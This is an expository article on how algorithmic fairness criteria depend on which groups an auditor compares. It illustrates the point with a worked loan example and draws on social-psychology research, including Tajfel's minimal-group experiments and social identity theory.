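# The Psychology of Group Categories and the Choice of Groups in Algorithmic Fairness

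## What fairness criteria compare, and why someone must choose the groups

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decision systems treat people fairly, and how to measure and correct unfair treatment. Banks, employers and courts use such systems to estimate who will repay a loan, do a job well or commit another crime. A system can be accurate overall and still make far more mistakes about one group than another. Most of the field's tests for this problem compare groups, such as women and men, or Black and white defendants.

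Since the 1950s, social psychologists have studied how people sort one another into groups, when people favour their own group, and why some ways of sorting matter much more in a society than others. Their research bears on which groups a fairness test should compare, a question computer scientists have often overlooked.

### Two criteria with an open variable

A fairness criterion is a measurable condition on an automated decision system, usually that some rate be equal across groups. Write D for the decision, with D = 1 if the system approves an applicant and D = 0 if it refuses. Write A for the attribute that defines the groups. An attribute is a variable such as sex or age, and each of its values picks out one group. The simplest criterion requires equal selection rates:

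P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b), for all groups a and b.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means that a system approves the same share of applicants in every group. Nobody expects exact equality in practice, so an auditor sets a tolerance. According to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), the tolerance usually requires either that the difference between two groups' approval rates stay below some small number or that the ratio of the rates be at least 0.8.

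Equal selection rates take no account of who would in fact have repaid. Let Y = 1 stand for an applicant who would repay. The true positive rate is the share of such applicants whom the system approves, and the criterion of equal true positive rates is

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b), for all groups a and b.

This criterion is commonly called equality of opportunity. Equalized odds also requires the same equality among people who would not repay (Y = 0).

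These formulas don't specify what A stands for. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writes of groups defined by "sensitive attributes like race, gender, or age", where "like" means that other attributes could be included. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, quotes a stock phrase from technical papers, "A represents the protected attribute (e.g., race or gender)". (A protected group is one that a law or a fairness criterion singles out for comparison with others.) Wang thinks it matters a good deal whether A is race or gender, and that researchers who carry a method over from one attribute to another should explicitly say why.

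Much can depend on the choice of groups. Suppose a bank receives 400 loan applications and approves 200, and that someone knows which applicants would have repaid. A real bank never learns this about the people it refuses.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Selection rate | Would repay | Approved among those who would repay | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 100 | 50% | 120 | 90 | 75% |
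| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| Recent migrants | 100 | 30 | 30% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All others | 300 | 170 | 57% | 190 | 155 | 82% |

Two auditors review the same 400 loan decisions. The one who sets A to sex finds perfect equality on both criteria. The one who sets A to migration status finds that migrants get loans at about half the rate of everyone else (a ratio of 0.53, well under 0.8), and that the bank turns away half of the migrants who would have repaid.

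Demanding equality for every possible attribute does not avoid the choice of groups. If a system approves some applicants and refuses others, the applicants can be divided into those two groups, and the selection rate is then 100% in one and 0% in the other. True positive rates also differ between them if the system approves at least one person who would repay and refuses another who would. Hu (2025), whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, makes a similar point about calibration, the requirement that a given risk score correspond to the same actual frequency in each group. A score can meet that requirement for men and women, or for Black and white people, but only a perfectly accurate score can meet it for all the groups to which people belong. Nobody would complain of unfairness to "refused applicants" as a group, but the formula contains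 no reason to exclude them, so someone has to supply one.

### Where the usual groups came from

The habit of comparing races and sexes comes partly from American law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred employers with 15 or more workers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also barred government agencies that receive federal funds, including public universities, from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Employers and universities used standardised tests to choose people, so it became urgent to know whether the tests discriminated on the forbidden grounds. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) trace the research that followed and find that between 1966 and 1976, testing specialists worked out many of the criteria that computer scientists rediscovered decades later.

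T. Anne Cleary gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. A test is biased for members of a group if a single formula for all groups, used to predict later success from test scores, gives predictions that are consistently too high or too low for them. She compared scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, with grades at three state-supported colleges. To do this, she had to identify which students were black, using an admissions office, a list kept by the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and class photographs. In 1971 Richard Darlington briefly described a criterion of zero correlation between group and score, which is similar to equal selection rates. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973.

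These researchers argued much more about formulas than about groups. The Act named five grounds of discrimination, but the testing literature of the 1960s and 1970s dealt mostly with race, and there mostly with black and white test-takers. Robert Guion, who wrote about hiring, defined unfair discrimination as occurring when people with equal chances of success on the job have unequal chances of getting the job. This definition does not mention groups, but a ban on racial discrimination is hard to enforce unless somebody can say who belongs to which race. As early as 1966, Guion remarked on how hard it was to establish "clear yardsticks by which people can be classified into convenient racial categories".

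Group boundaries could directly affect a person's prospects. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began to rank each test-taker only against members of the same ethnic group, so a person's percentile depended on which group officials assigned them to. Congress banned the practice in 1991. By then researchers had long since stopped looking for a formula for test fairness, without agreeing on which criterion to prefer. Hutchinson and Mitchell drew lessons from this history for machine learning, and recommended, among other things, examining more closely how researchers define subgroups, including whether to treat them as discrete categories at all.

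### How researchers choose groups now

A 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, shaped much of the present debate. The news site ProPublica reported that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white ones. The tool's defenders replied that a given score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Computer scientists then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfectly accurate tool can meet both standards. The two sides disagreed about which rate to equalise, but both compared the same groups, Black and white defendants.

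*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examines how researchers handled racial groups in 60 fairness papers that mention race, all from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, a leading conference in the field. Twenty-four of the papers mention race but never formalise it, and another 12 leave the categories abstract, for whoever applies the method to fill in. The remaining 24 use specific categories, with 14 different schemes among them. The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, was Black and white or something close to it. No paper used the exact scheme of the US census, and researchers disclosed how they had classified people of more than one race in only three.

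Only 13 of the 60 papers gave a reason for the scheme they used. Among the 24 with specific categories, 9 did. The reasons were often practical: the data came that way, the algorithm accepted only two groups, or the smaller groups had too few members for stable statistics. Researchers may have had good reasons that they didn't print, but readers could seldom tell why a paper compared these groups and not others. The sample is also narrow, covering only three early years of one conference.

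Newer counts suggest that the practice has continued. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 142 publications, including 69 that used the COMPAS data, which record six racial categories. Of the 59 publications that gave enough detail to check, 53 reduced race to two groups, either by dropping people or by merging categories, and one kept all six. The main sample ends in 2021, but a smaller check of papers from 2023 found much the same habits. An audit method for hiring software, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), also restricts race in COMPAS to the two largest groups, following ProPublica's filtering. Wang points out that dividing Americans into Black and white would have left out 11% of the population in 2023.

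Researchers also study some attributes much more often than others. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems from ten years of leading conferences. Gender came up in 151 of them, race or ethnicity in 57, age in 39, religion in 36 and nationality in 25. These figures measure attention, not harm, so they cannot show that gender gets too much attention. But they do mean that the bank in the example would more likely face the auditor who finds nothing.

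Simson and colleagues also tested whether these choices alter results. Nine of the publications they reviewed had used the same records of telephone marketing by a Portuguese bank, but they differed in the version of the data, in whether they protected age, job or marital status, and in where they split age into two groups, which made seven distinct set-ups. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each set-up and ranked them. The rankings by predictive performance were fairly stable across set-ups, with an average rank correlation of 0.75. The average correlation was only 0.04 when they ranked the models by how close they came to equalized odds, so the fairest model under one set-up could rank anywhere under another. Some of this must come from the different versions of the data, so the experiment does not isolate the choice of groups. But anyone who picked a model for its fairness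 on these data would have made a choice that depended largely on how someone had earlier decided to code the customers.

### Terms from psychology and philosophy

A social category is a class of people that members of a society recognise and use when they deal with one another. Recent migrants are a social category in many countries, while applicants whose reference number ends in 7 are not, even though a computer can pick out either group just as easily. The social meaning of a category consists of the beliefs, expectations and treatment that a society attaches to membership, such as what neighbours assume about a migrant's income or how a clerk speaks to a migrant.

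Psychologists call the group a person belongs to the in-group, and the group they do not belong to the out-group. Both depend on the comparison being made. A migrant woman and a native-born woman share an in-group when women are compared with men, but belong to different groups when migrants are compared with natives.

The word "salience" has two uses that are easy to confuse. Psychological salience is the degree to which a person is using a category at a given moment, and it changes with the situation. A loan officer may think of an applicant as a foreigner on hearing an accent, and as a fellow parent a minute later when the conversation turns to schools. Philosophers call a group socially salient when perceived membership in it shapes social interactions across many settings. Supporters of two village football teams can be psychologically salient to one another during a match without being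 socially salient groups. A person's race can affect how others treat them across a whole society, even when nobody present is thinking about it.

When writers on fairness call groups salient, they generally mean it in the philosophers' sense. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) ties group fairness to socially salient groups because theories of discrimination focus on them. But Abdu and colleagues found that only about 17% of the papers they reviewed described race in terms of social salience, while 45% described it in terms of legal protection.

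### Four views on the choice

Those who start from social meaning would protect the groups that organise life across a whole society. For this reason, *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, treats race and gender as special concerns but not left-handedness, unless left-handed people came to lose opportunities throughout society. Advocates of subgroup fairness want a criterion to hold for every group in a very large, formally defined collection, including intersectional groups such as older migrant women, whether or not anyone recognises those groups in daily life. Lawyers usually begin from the lists in anti-discrimination statutes. Some writers would extend protection to algorithmic groups, which are sets of people whom a system treats alike because of a data pattern that has no social meaning and does not track a protected group. Other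 critics, including *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) and *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), object to the variable A itself because they take race to be a matter of rank and relations between people, which a single entry in each person's record cannot capture.

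## Tajfel's experiments with arbitrary groups

Races, sexes and nationalities have histories, and their members usually have rival interests and firm beliefs about the other groups. When people treat members of such groups unequally, it is hard to tell how much the history or rivalry contributes, and whether merely dividing people into two groups would have some effect by itself. Around 1970, Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, created groups with no history or rivalry and observed how their members treated one another.

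### Sherif's summer camp

Competition was then a leading explanation of hostility between groups. The best-known evidence came from summer camps that the Turkish-born psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran in the United States. Psychology Concepts' *Robbers Cave Study* recounts that in 1954 Sherif and his colleagues took 22 white boys aged 11 to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma for what the boys thought was an ordinary camp. The researchers divided them into two groups and kept the groups apart for a week, each unaware of the other, while they settled into their own routines and roles. Then the groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, competed for prizes in a tournament. The boys were soon trading insults and raiding each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did little to reduce the hostility, but it eased when the groups worked together on tasks that neither could manage alone.

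Sherif's camp study showed that competition can turn ordinary boys against one another, but not that hostility requires competition. By the time the tournament began, each group had spent a week together and had its own leaders and habits, which might have divided the boys even with no prize at stake. Tajfel and Turner (1979) later wrote that an open conflict that one side must lose will often be enough to make people act as members of a group, but that people also act that way without one. They thought that Sherif's own studies contained some evidence of this.

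### Labels on lines

Tajfel already had some reason to think that division alone might matter. In 1959 he proposed that sorting things into two classes leads people to exaggerate the differences between the classes (contrast) and underestimate the differences within each class (assimilation). Psychologists usually call the two effects together accentuation.

He first tested the idea on material with no social content. In 1963 Tajfel and Wilkes showed people eight lines, one at a time, and asked them to estimate the length of each. Every line was about 5% longer than the next shorter one. For some participants, the four shorter lines carried the letter A and the four longer ones the letter B. Other participants saw no letters, or saw letters that had nothing to do with length. According to Brown (1995), in *Prejudice*, people who saw the systematic letters put the difference between the longest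 A line and the shortest B line at about 2 cm, roughly twice its true size. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *Memory-Based Judgments About Multiple Categories*, give averages from the same experiment for all eight lines:

| | Four shorter lines | Four longer lines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True length | 17.48 cm | 21.23 cm | 3.75 cm |
| Estimates without systematic letters | 17.76 cm | 22.20 cm | 4.44 cm |
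| Estimates with A and B | 17.29 cm | 22.63 cm | 5.34 cm |

People exaggerated the difference even without useful letters, so the effect of the letters is the gap between the last two rows, 0.9 cm. That is modest, but participants could see the lines clearly and did not need the letters to judge their length. Assimilation, a shrinking of the judged differences between lines with the same letter, did not appear overall, although Brown reports some sign of it towards the end of the session.

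Later researchers found accentuation in judgements closer to social life. J. Richard Eiser asked people how permissive various statements about recreational drugs were. When he attributed the permissive statements to one newspaper and the restrictive ones to another, people judged the two kinds to be further apart. Willem Doise and colleagues had schoolchildren pick adjectives to describe photographs of three boys and then of three girls. Children who knew from the start that they would judge both sexes described boys and girls as more different, and children of the same sex as more alike, than children who did not expect the second set. *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation* reports that the line experiment was successfully repeated with Belgian and American participants, though the strength of the effect depended on how familiar they were with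 the unit, inches or centimetres.

Krueger and Clement found a similar distortion in people's memory of the weather. They asked 177 students to estimate the average temperatures of 48 days in Providence, Rhode Island. Temperatures there change gradually, but months have sharp boundaries. The students exaggerated the change between days in neighbouring months and underestimated the change between days in the same month. A second experiment suggested that the underestimation within months, called assimilation, could alone account for the pattern, which is almost the reverse of what Tajfel and Wilkes had found. There is therefore more agreement among psychologists that categories distort judgement than about which of the two distortions is responsible.

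The line experiment is in one respect a poor model of an arbitrary group, because the letters A and B affected estimates only when they corresponded to a real difference in length. In the group experiments that came next, the labels did not correspond to any real difference.

### The Bristol schoolboys

Before Tajfel's experiments, Jaap Rabbie and Murray Horwitz ran a similar study, published in 1969 and described by Brown. They randomly divided Dutch schoolchildren who did not know one another into "greens" and "blues", supposedly for administrative reasons. In some sessions, a coin toss then decided which group would get new transistor radios and which would get nothing. Afterwards the children rated one another. Those who had won or lost together rated their own group more favourably, but those who shared only a colour apparently did not. Rabbie and Horwitz concluded that a label was not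 enough and that people also needed a common fate. They later withdrew that conclusion because, when they added more children to the colour-only condition, a statistically significant preference appeared there too.

Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, looked for favouritism in what people did with money as well as in their ratings. To rule out self-interest and earlier hostility as explanations for discrimination, they used what psychologists now call minimal groups. The experimenter forms these groups on a trivial or random basis, and the members have no history, contact or shared interest as a group.

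The first experiment, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, involved 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from a single school in Bristol, who came to the laboratory eight at a time. The boys knew one another, so the experimenters had to take care that friendships did not decide the outcome. The procedure went like this:

1. The experimenter flashed clusters of dots on a screen, and each boy wrote down how many he thought there were. The task was only a pretext. In a modern version from JoVE, a video journal of laboratory methods, each of forty clusters stays on the screen for at most half a second, too briefly for anyone to count.
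2. The experimenter told each boy privately that he belonged with the "overestimators" or the "underestimators". In fact the assignment was random.
3. Each boy then worked alone through a booklet. Every page offered a row of number pairs, and he had to choose one pair. The two numbers were sums of money for two other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group. Each point was worth a tenth of a penny.
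4. No boy ever awarded money to himself. At the end he would collect whatever the others had awarded him.

Code numbers kept a boy from rewarding his friends. The rule against paying oneself removed the most obvious selfish motive, since nothing a boy chose on his own pages changed his own earnings. (Whether he might still have hoped that others in his group would favour him in return is one of the disputes about why the effect occurs.)

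On some pages, a boy divided points between two members of his own group or two members of the other group. The boys divided these points about equally, according to the textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When one recipient came from each group, they gave more to their own side. The roughly equal splits when both recipients came from the same group rule out the possibility that the boys were choosing carelessly or did not think of equality.

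The second experiment used a different pretext. Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination* reports that 48 boys took part, again aged 14 and 15. They looked at slides of abstract paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, said which they preferred, and were told that they belonged to the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group", though the groups were again assigned at random. The main advance was the choice of number pairs, which let the researchers test what the boys were trying to achieve.

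### What the boys were trying to achieve

Some pages could not be used to tell one motive from another. Brown reproduces one on which the pairs run from 18 points for the in-group member and 5 for the out-group member, through 12/11 and 11/12, down to 5/18. Every pair adds up to 23, so a boy could not increase the total, and the pair that gave his own group the most, 18/5, also put it furthest ahead. Most boys favoured their own group, but only moderately. The average choice fell between 14/9 and 13/10, about a third of the way from an even split to 18/5.

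Another page separates the motives. It has 13 pairs, with the in-group member's points first: 7/1, 8/3, 9/5, 10/7, 11/9, 12/11, 13/13, 14/15, 15/17, 16/19, 17/21, 18/23 and 19/25. Each pair gives the in-group member one more point than the pair before it and the out-group member two more. Both gain across the page, but the in-group member goes from six points ahead to six points behind.

| Choice (in-group/out-group) | Total | In-group's lead | Aim that this choice serves best |
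|---|---|---|---|
| 7/1 | 8 | +6 | Maximum difference: put the in-group as far ahead as possible |
| 12/11 | 23 | +1 | |
| 13/13 | 26 | 0 | Fairness: give both the same |
| 16/19 | 35 | −3 | |
| 19/25 | 44 | −6 | Joint profit and in-group profit: the largest total, and the most for the in-group member |

A boy who wanted the most money for his own side should choose 19/25, and so should one who wanted to get the most money out of the experimenters. Only a boy who cared about being ahead would accept 7 points for his side to hold the others to 1. Brown reports that the average choice lay between 13/13 and 12/11, so on average the in-group recipient got six or seven points fewer than he could have, but slightly more than the out-group recipient.

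Psychologists have often cited this sacrifice as a sign that people will accept less to keep their group ahead, but this page alone is weaker evidence of that than it looks. A boy who cared only about equality would choose 13/13, which gives up six of those seven points. The average choice was less than one step from 13/13. At a tenth of a penny a point, choosing 12/11 instead of 19/25 cost the in-group member seven-tenths of a penny.

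To separate partiality from fairness, researchers give each page twice and swap the groups the second time. On the swapped page the pairs run from 1/7 to 25/19, again with the in-group first, and 25/19 now gives the largest total, the most to the in-group and the biggest in-group lead. They count how many steps a boy's choice lies from the pair with the largest total on each page, then subtract the swapped page's count from the original's. Someone who cares only about the in-group's lead picks 7/1 on the first page (12 steps) and 25/19 on the second (0 steps), for a score of 12. A fair person picks 13/13 both times, six steps each, and scores 0. So does a person who cares only about the total, or only about in-group profit. Psychologists call such a score the "pull" of one aim against another, here maximum difference against total profit and in-group profit.

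*Social Categorization, Intergroup Behaviour and Self-Esteem* (Hogg, Turner and colleagues, 1986) used pulls of this kind in an experiment with 52 Bristol schoolboys aged 11 and 12. Some of the boys were told to win as many points as possible for their own group. If they had chosen the highest in-group figure every time, their pull towards maximum difference would have been zero, but it averaged 6.23 out of a possible 12. They gave up points for their own group, against instructions, to keep the other group further behind. Boys told to earn as much as possible for both groups together mostly moved towards equality rather than the largest total.

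Other boys in the same study heard nothing about groups and divided points between themselves and one other person. Those told to win as much as possible for themselves also sacrificed points for a bigger lead, with an average pull of 4.83. The difference between the group and individual conditions on this measure was not statistically reliable, and there were only 13 boys in each condition. People may therefore want to come out ahead in comparisons generally, and groups give them an occasion to act on that desire.

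Fairness was a strong influence throughout. Brown concludes from several studies that people in these experiments regularly use only two of the available strategies, equal division and favouring their own group. They rarely choose the largest total. *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, Tajfel's 1970 account for general readers in Scientific American, carries the message that mere division into groups is apparently enough to trigger discrimination. That message is correct but incomplete, because the boys who discriminated were mostly trying to be fair as well, and their choices were a compromise between the two.

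### Groups or similar individuals?

Boys in the "Klee group" supposedly shared a taste in painting, so they might have favoured each other because they were alike rather than because they belonged to the same group. Michael Billig and Tajfel tried to separate these explanations in 1973. They put some boys into groups openly at random, and told others which people shared their preferences without mentioning groups. Other boys had both a group and a shared preference, or neither. Boys in random groups still favoured their own, and group membership had more effect than similarity. Billig and Tajfel remarked that "just by inserting the word 'group' into the experimental instructions" they seemed to have changed how the boys understood the situation. Ramsey quotes this remark in *Group bias and discrimination* to challenge it.

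Ramsey objects that random assignment does not remove similarity. If a coin toss decides the groups, members of each group share a coin result that members of the other group don't. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, therefore kept the coin tosses and arbitrary judgements but removed the groups. Participants in Britain, 238 in each experiment, divided money between other people on matrices like Tajfel's, knowing only whose results matched their own, and they favoured those people. A further experiment with 476 participants compared this arrangement directly with the classic one, and the same general kind of pattern appeared in both.

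Deschrijver and Ramsey also tried a simpler task with 75 people per experiment. Each participant learned whether another person's arbitrary result matched their own, then decided how much money that person should get. Participants gave 43.1% more when the results matched. In a University of Sydney press release about the study, *Discrimination can arise from individual random differences* (2025), Ramsey suggested that noticing a difference may produce a mildly unpleasant conflict signal in the brain. The experiments did not measure this signal.

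These results are compatible with those of 1973 if a shared result produces some favouritism and a group label can add more. Ramsey says that groups and social identity still matter, and that differences between individuals cannot fully explain the behaviour. Not every study finds an effect of similarity. In the individual condition of the 1986 experiment, Hogg and colleagues found no clear evidence that boys were more generous to people who shared their taste in paintings. However, the sample was small, and the boys were dividing points between another person and themselves.

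Tajfel showed that people can treat others unequally based on a distinction with no social meaning. In 2025, Deschrijver and Ramsey suggested that people may do so even before anyone has described those on either side of the distinction as a group.

### How general the effect is

By 1995, Brown had counted more than 20 replications in several countries. A chapter by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, describes a review by Pechar and Kranton (2017) of more than four decades of such studies. The effect varies considerably with how researchers set up the groups. People favour their own group more when they believe they chose it, or when its members share a common fate, as Rabbie and Horwitz's radio winners did. Reminders of loyalty or competition increase favouritism, and reminders of equality reduce it. Studies of other factors, such as status, have given contradictory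 results. High-status groups discriminated more than low-status ones in some studies, less in others, and to the same degree in others.

Pechar and Kranton reviewed the studies and found only weak support for psychologists' long-held belief that people discriminate less when they hand out something unpleasant, such as fines or losses, than when they hand out money. A few studies confirm the belief, while others find no difference. This mixed evidence makes the research harder to apply to automated decisions, because many of those decisions, such as refusing a loan or extending a detention, impose a burden on someone.

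An average can also hide large differences between people. Suppose six boys averaged 12/11 on the page with 13 pairs. All six might have chosen that slightly partial pair. But the average would be the same if five of them had not discriminated at all and chosen 13/13, while the sixth chose 7/1.

Evidence from another design suggests that something like the second case does occur. Kranton, Pease and colleagues (2012) sorted the same people into groups twice, once by taste in paintings and once by political affiliation. When facing someone from outside their group, 20% of participants made choices that reduced the total payoff and cost them money. Some of the others may have been biased in milder ways. Democrats and Republicans behaved more selfishly and competitively towards out-group members when the groups were political, while people who called themselves Independents did not show the same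 pattern. Unlike Tajfel's boys, these participants could gain or lose money themselves, so the 20% figure does not carry over directly to his experiments. The result still makes it risky to assume that an average describes how everyone behaves.

Most of the early participants were schoolboys or students in Western countries. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report a 2014 comparison in which Americans showed more in-group favouritism than Japanese participants. They also describe a 20-country study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), who found favouritism in every country but to very different degrees. Government effectiveness and cultural individualism helped to predict how much people discriminated, sometimes in the opposite direction from what existing theories predicted. Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real- and minimal-group biases*, have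 registered a plan for a larger study, with more than 200 participants in each of more than 50 nations. The project, the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008*, will compare favouritism towards an arbitrary group with favouritism towards a first cousin and towards a fellow national, which should help to show how much of ordinary favouritism a minimal group can reproduce.

The number of groups may also matter. Nearly all the early experiments used two. Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995), in *The minimal group paradigm*, divided people into three groups, compared them with an ordinary two-group experiment, and found no significant favouritism with three. This single null result could come from a small sample or a change in the task. But if the finding holds up, part of the favouritism in two-group experiments is a response to choosing between two sides rather than to belonging to a group.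 That would matter outside the laboratory, because most societies contain more than two ethnic or religious groups.

### Arbitrary groups alongside real ones

Minimal group experiments remove everything that makes real groups important, so they cannot show by themselves how an arbitrary division compares with sex, race or religion. A few researchers have studied the two kinds of division together. In an experiment that Brown describes, Jean-Claude Deschamps and Doise sat boys and girls around a table to play games. When the boys occupied two sides and the girls the other two, children of each sex thought their own sex had done better. In another condition, the experimenter gave red pens to half the boys and half the girls and blue pens to the rest, and remarked that there was now a red group and a blue group. These children showed no bias towards their own sex.

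Later laboratory studies partly confirmed this. When two equally important divisions cut across each other, bias largely disappears towards people who share at least one of the two categories with the participant, but seems to increase towards people who share neither. Averaging over one attribute at a time would miss this increase, since it affects only a particular combination of attributes.

Outside the laboratory, one category often matters more than the others. Marilynn Brewer and colleagues asked Cantonese children in Hong Kong how much they liked imaginary children of either sex and of four ethnic backgrounds. Sex had the greatest influence. The children liked a Cantonese child of the opposite sex no more than an Indian child of their own sex. Among Muslims and Hindus in Bangladesh, Miles Hewstone and colleagues found that religion mattered most. People rated anyone of their own religion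 positively and anyone of the other religion much less positively, whatever the person's nationality or language. A general tendency to favour any group one belongs to does not easily explain why the most important category differed between the two places.

Straka, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes*, tested whether bias towards an arbitrary group and racial bias were linked in individual children. Children in a racially diverse sample showed the usual preference for their arbitrary group. This preference did not differ significantly between racial and ethnic backgrounds, though some exploratory analyses suggested that there were differences. But the strength of a child's preference for their arbitrary group was unrelated to the child's preference among racial groups. If racial preference were mostly the minimal group effect with skin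 colour as the label, children with a stronger preference for their arbitrary group should have tended to prefer their own race more strongly too.

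## Rival explanations of why people favour their own group

Psychologists disagree about why Tajfel's boys favoured strangers who shared an arbitrary label with them, since the boys gained nothing for themselves by doing so. Some think the boys wanted their own group to come out ahead of the other. Others think that the label briefly changed how the boys saw themselves, that each boy expected his group to return the favour, or that the boys did what the task seemed to call for. These explanations lead to different predictions about which groups people will favour and how easily that can change.

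### Social identity theory

The best-known explanation grew directly out of the Bristol experiments. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner defined a person's social identity as the parts of their self-image that come from the social categories they feel they belong to. On their account, people first sort themselves and others into categories and come to see one of these as part of who they are. They then compare their group with another on something they value. Because people want to think well of themselves, they try to make the comparison favour their own group. Psychologists call this aim positive distinctiveness.

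In the laboratory, the two groups could differ only in how much money their members received. A boy who wanted his group to compare well therefore had to give it more money than the other group, and he might accept a smaller sum for his own group if the other group got even less.

The theory predicts this effect only for some labels. Tajfel and Turner thought that people must identify with a group before its standing matters to them, and must see the other group as a sensible comparison. Turner and Rupert Brown tested the second condition in 1976 with children who divided payments between their own group and another, whose performance was sometimes relevant to a comparison with their own and sometimes not. Children who cared only about money would have treated both kinds of group alike, but these children discriminated more against the relevant one. On some measures, however, this held only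 when the rewards were large, and the pattern reversed when they were small.

### What low-status groups do

People who want their group to compare well have a problem if it ranks low. Studies have found two responses to this, and competition alone does not easily explain either. Sherif's view that hostility comes from competition over scarce goods suggests that members of low-ranking groups should resent the group above them, but for decades studies often found that Black Americans, French Canadians and New Zealand Maoris rated their own group poorly and the dominant group favourably. By the 1970s, newer studies were finding that members of the same groups rated themselves positively and often made new political demands, although many were materially better off than before.

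Tajfel and Turner distinguished three responses to low status. In individual mobility, a person tries to move to a higher-ranking group, or at least keeps a distance from other members of their own. This leaves the group's position unchanged and may make it harder for members to act together, because they identify with the group less.

Social creativity changes the terms of the comparison. A group can choose a new dimension to compare. In an experiment by Gérard Lemaine, children who had poor materials for building a hut turned their attention to constructions around it. A group can also reverse the value of an attribute, as in the slogan "Black is beautiful", or compare itself with a different group. A 1972 study found higher self-esteem among Black Americans who compared themselves with other Black people than among those who compared themselves with whites. These strategies don't necessarily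 improve a group's income or housing. Tajfel and Turner thought that comparisons between poor groups could also create needless rivalry.

The third response, social competition, is a direct attempt to reverse the ranking, which leads to open conflict when the ranking determines who gets scarce resources.

People's choice among these responses depends partly on whether they believe they can leave their group. If they think they can't, it also matters whether they see the hierarchy as legitimate and stable. Two football teams that finish first and second accept the result, but they compete just as hard next season because either could win. A group that sees its low rank as part of a fixed order may not compare itself with higher-ranked groups at all. Once its members can imagine a different outcome and think the present one unfair, they should start to compete. Dominant groups can feel insecure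 too. According to Tajfel and Turner, Southern whites quickly replaced their patronising image of Black people as childlike with an openly hostile one after the American Civil War.

*Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) reviews decades of experiments that tested these predictions by varying status, legitimacy, stability and the ease of changing groups. Researchers could predict reasonably well how much people would favour their own group, especially once they knew how strongly people identified with it. The early experiments relied heavily on minimal groups, but researchers later obtained similar results with real social categories.

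### Does favouritism make people feel better?

Evidence for the motive itself is weaker. In 1990 Michael Hogg and Dominic Abrams predicted from the theory that favouring one's own group should raise self-esteem and that people with low self-esteem should favour their group more.

Lemyre and Smith (1985), in *Intergroup Discrimination and Self-Esteem in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, tested the first prediction with 135 students in a lecture hall at the University of British Columbia. Each student drew a slip of paper. Three-quarters of the slips placed the student in "Group Red", supposedly one of two random groups, and the rest mentioned no group. The students then completed booklets containing a points task and five measures of self-esteem, in varying order. The table gives average scores on an index that combines the five measures, with zero as the average for all participants.

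| Group label? | Task before the self-esteem measures | Students | Self-esteem index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 19 | 0.29 |
| No | Divide points between two strangers | 19 | −0.23 |
| Yes | None | 17 | −0.03 |
| Yes | Divide points between a Red and a Blue | 18 | 0.30 |
| Yes | Divide points between two Reds | 13 | −0.28 |
| Yes | Divide points between two Blues | 16 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Red and Blue, with only equal splits on offer | 17 | −0.33 |
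| Yes | Red and Blue, with only splits that favour Red on offer | 16 | 0.17 |

Among students with a label, those who could favour Red had higher self-esteem afterwards than those who could not. Students who had no choice but to favour Red had about the same self-esteem as those who chose freely, which suggests that seeing Red ahead helped, regardless of who had decided it.

But students with no label and no task had as much self-esteem as those who favoured their group. Favouritism therefore seems to have restored self-esteem rather than raised it above its usual level. Lemyre and Smith suggested that being in a group creates a comparison that people find mildly threatening until they can settle it. That cannot fully explain the results, since students who had no label but divided points between two strangers also had low self-esteem. Lemyre and Smith thought that these students might have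 worried about what others were deciding about them, or found the task puzzling.

Mark Rubin and Miles Hewstone reviewed more than 40 studies in *Social identity theory's self-esteem hypothesis* (1998) and found more support for the first prediction than for the second. In 2000 Christopher Aberson and colleagues combined 34 studies and found that people with high self-esteem showed more favouritism than people with low self-esteem, the reverse of what Hogg and Abrams had proposed.

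The measures of favouritism in those reviews mix two attitudes. Someone who gives the in-group more points than the out-group may like the in-group, dislike the out-group, or both. Rivera, Vu and Backstrom (2024), in *Self-esteem, ingroup favoritism, and outgroup evaluations*, separated the two attitudes using 37 samples with up to 15,764 participants. People with high self-esteem liked their own group more and also liked the out-group somewhat more. They may have a kinder view of people in general, including themselves. However, to separate the attitudes, Rivera and colleagues had to leave out studies in which people divided a single set of points between the groups, so their result does not bear directly on tasks like Tajfel's.

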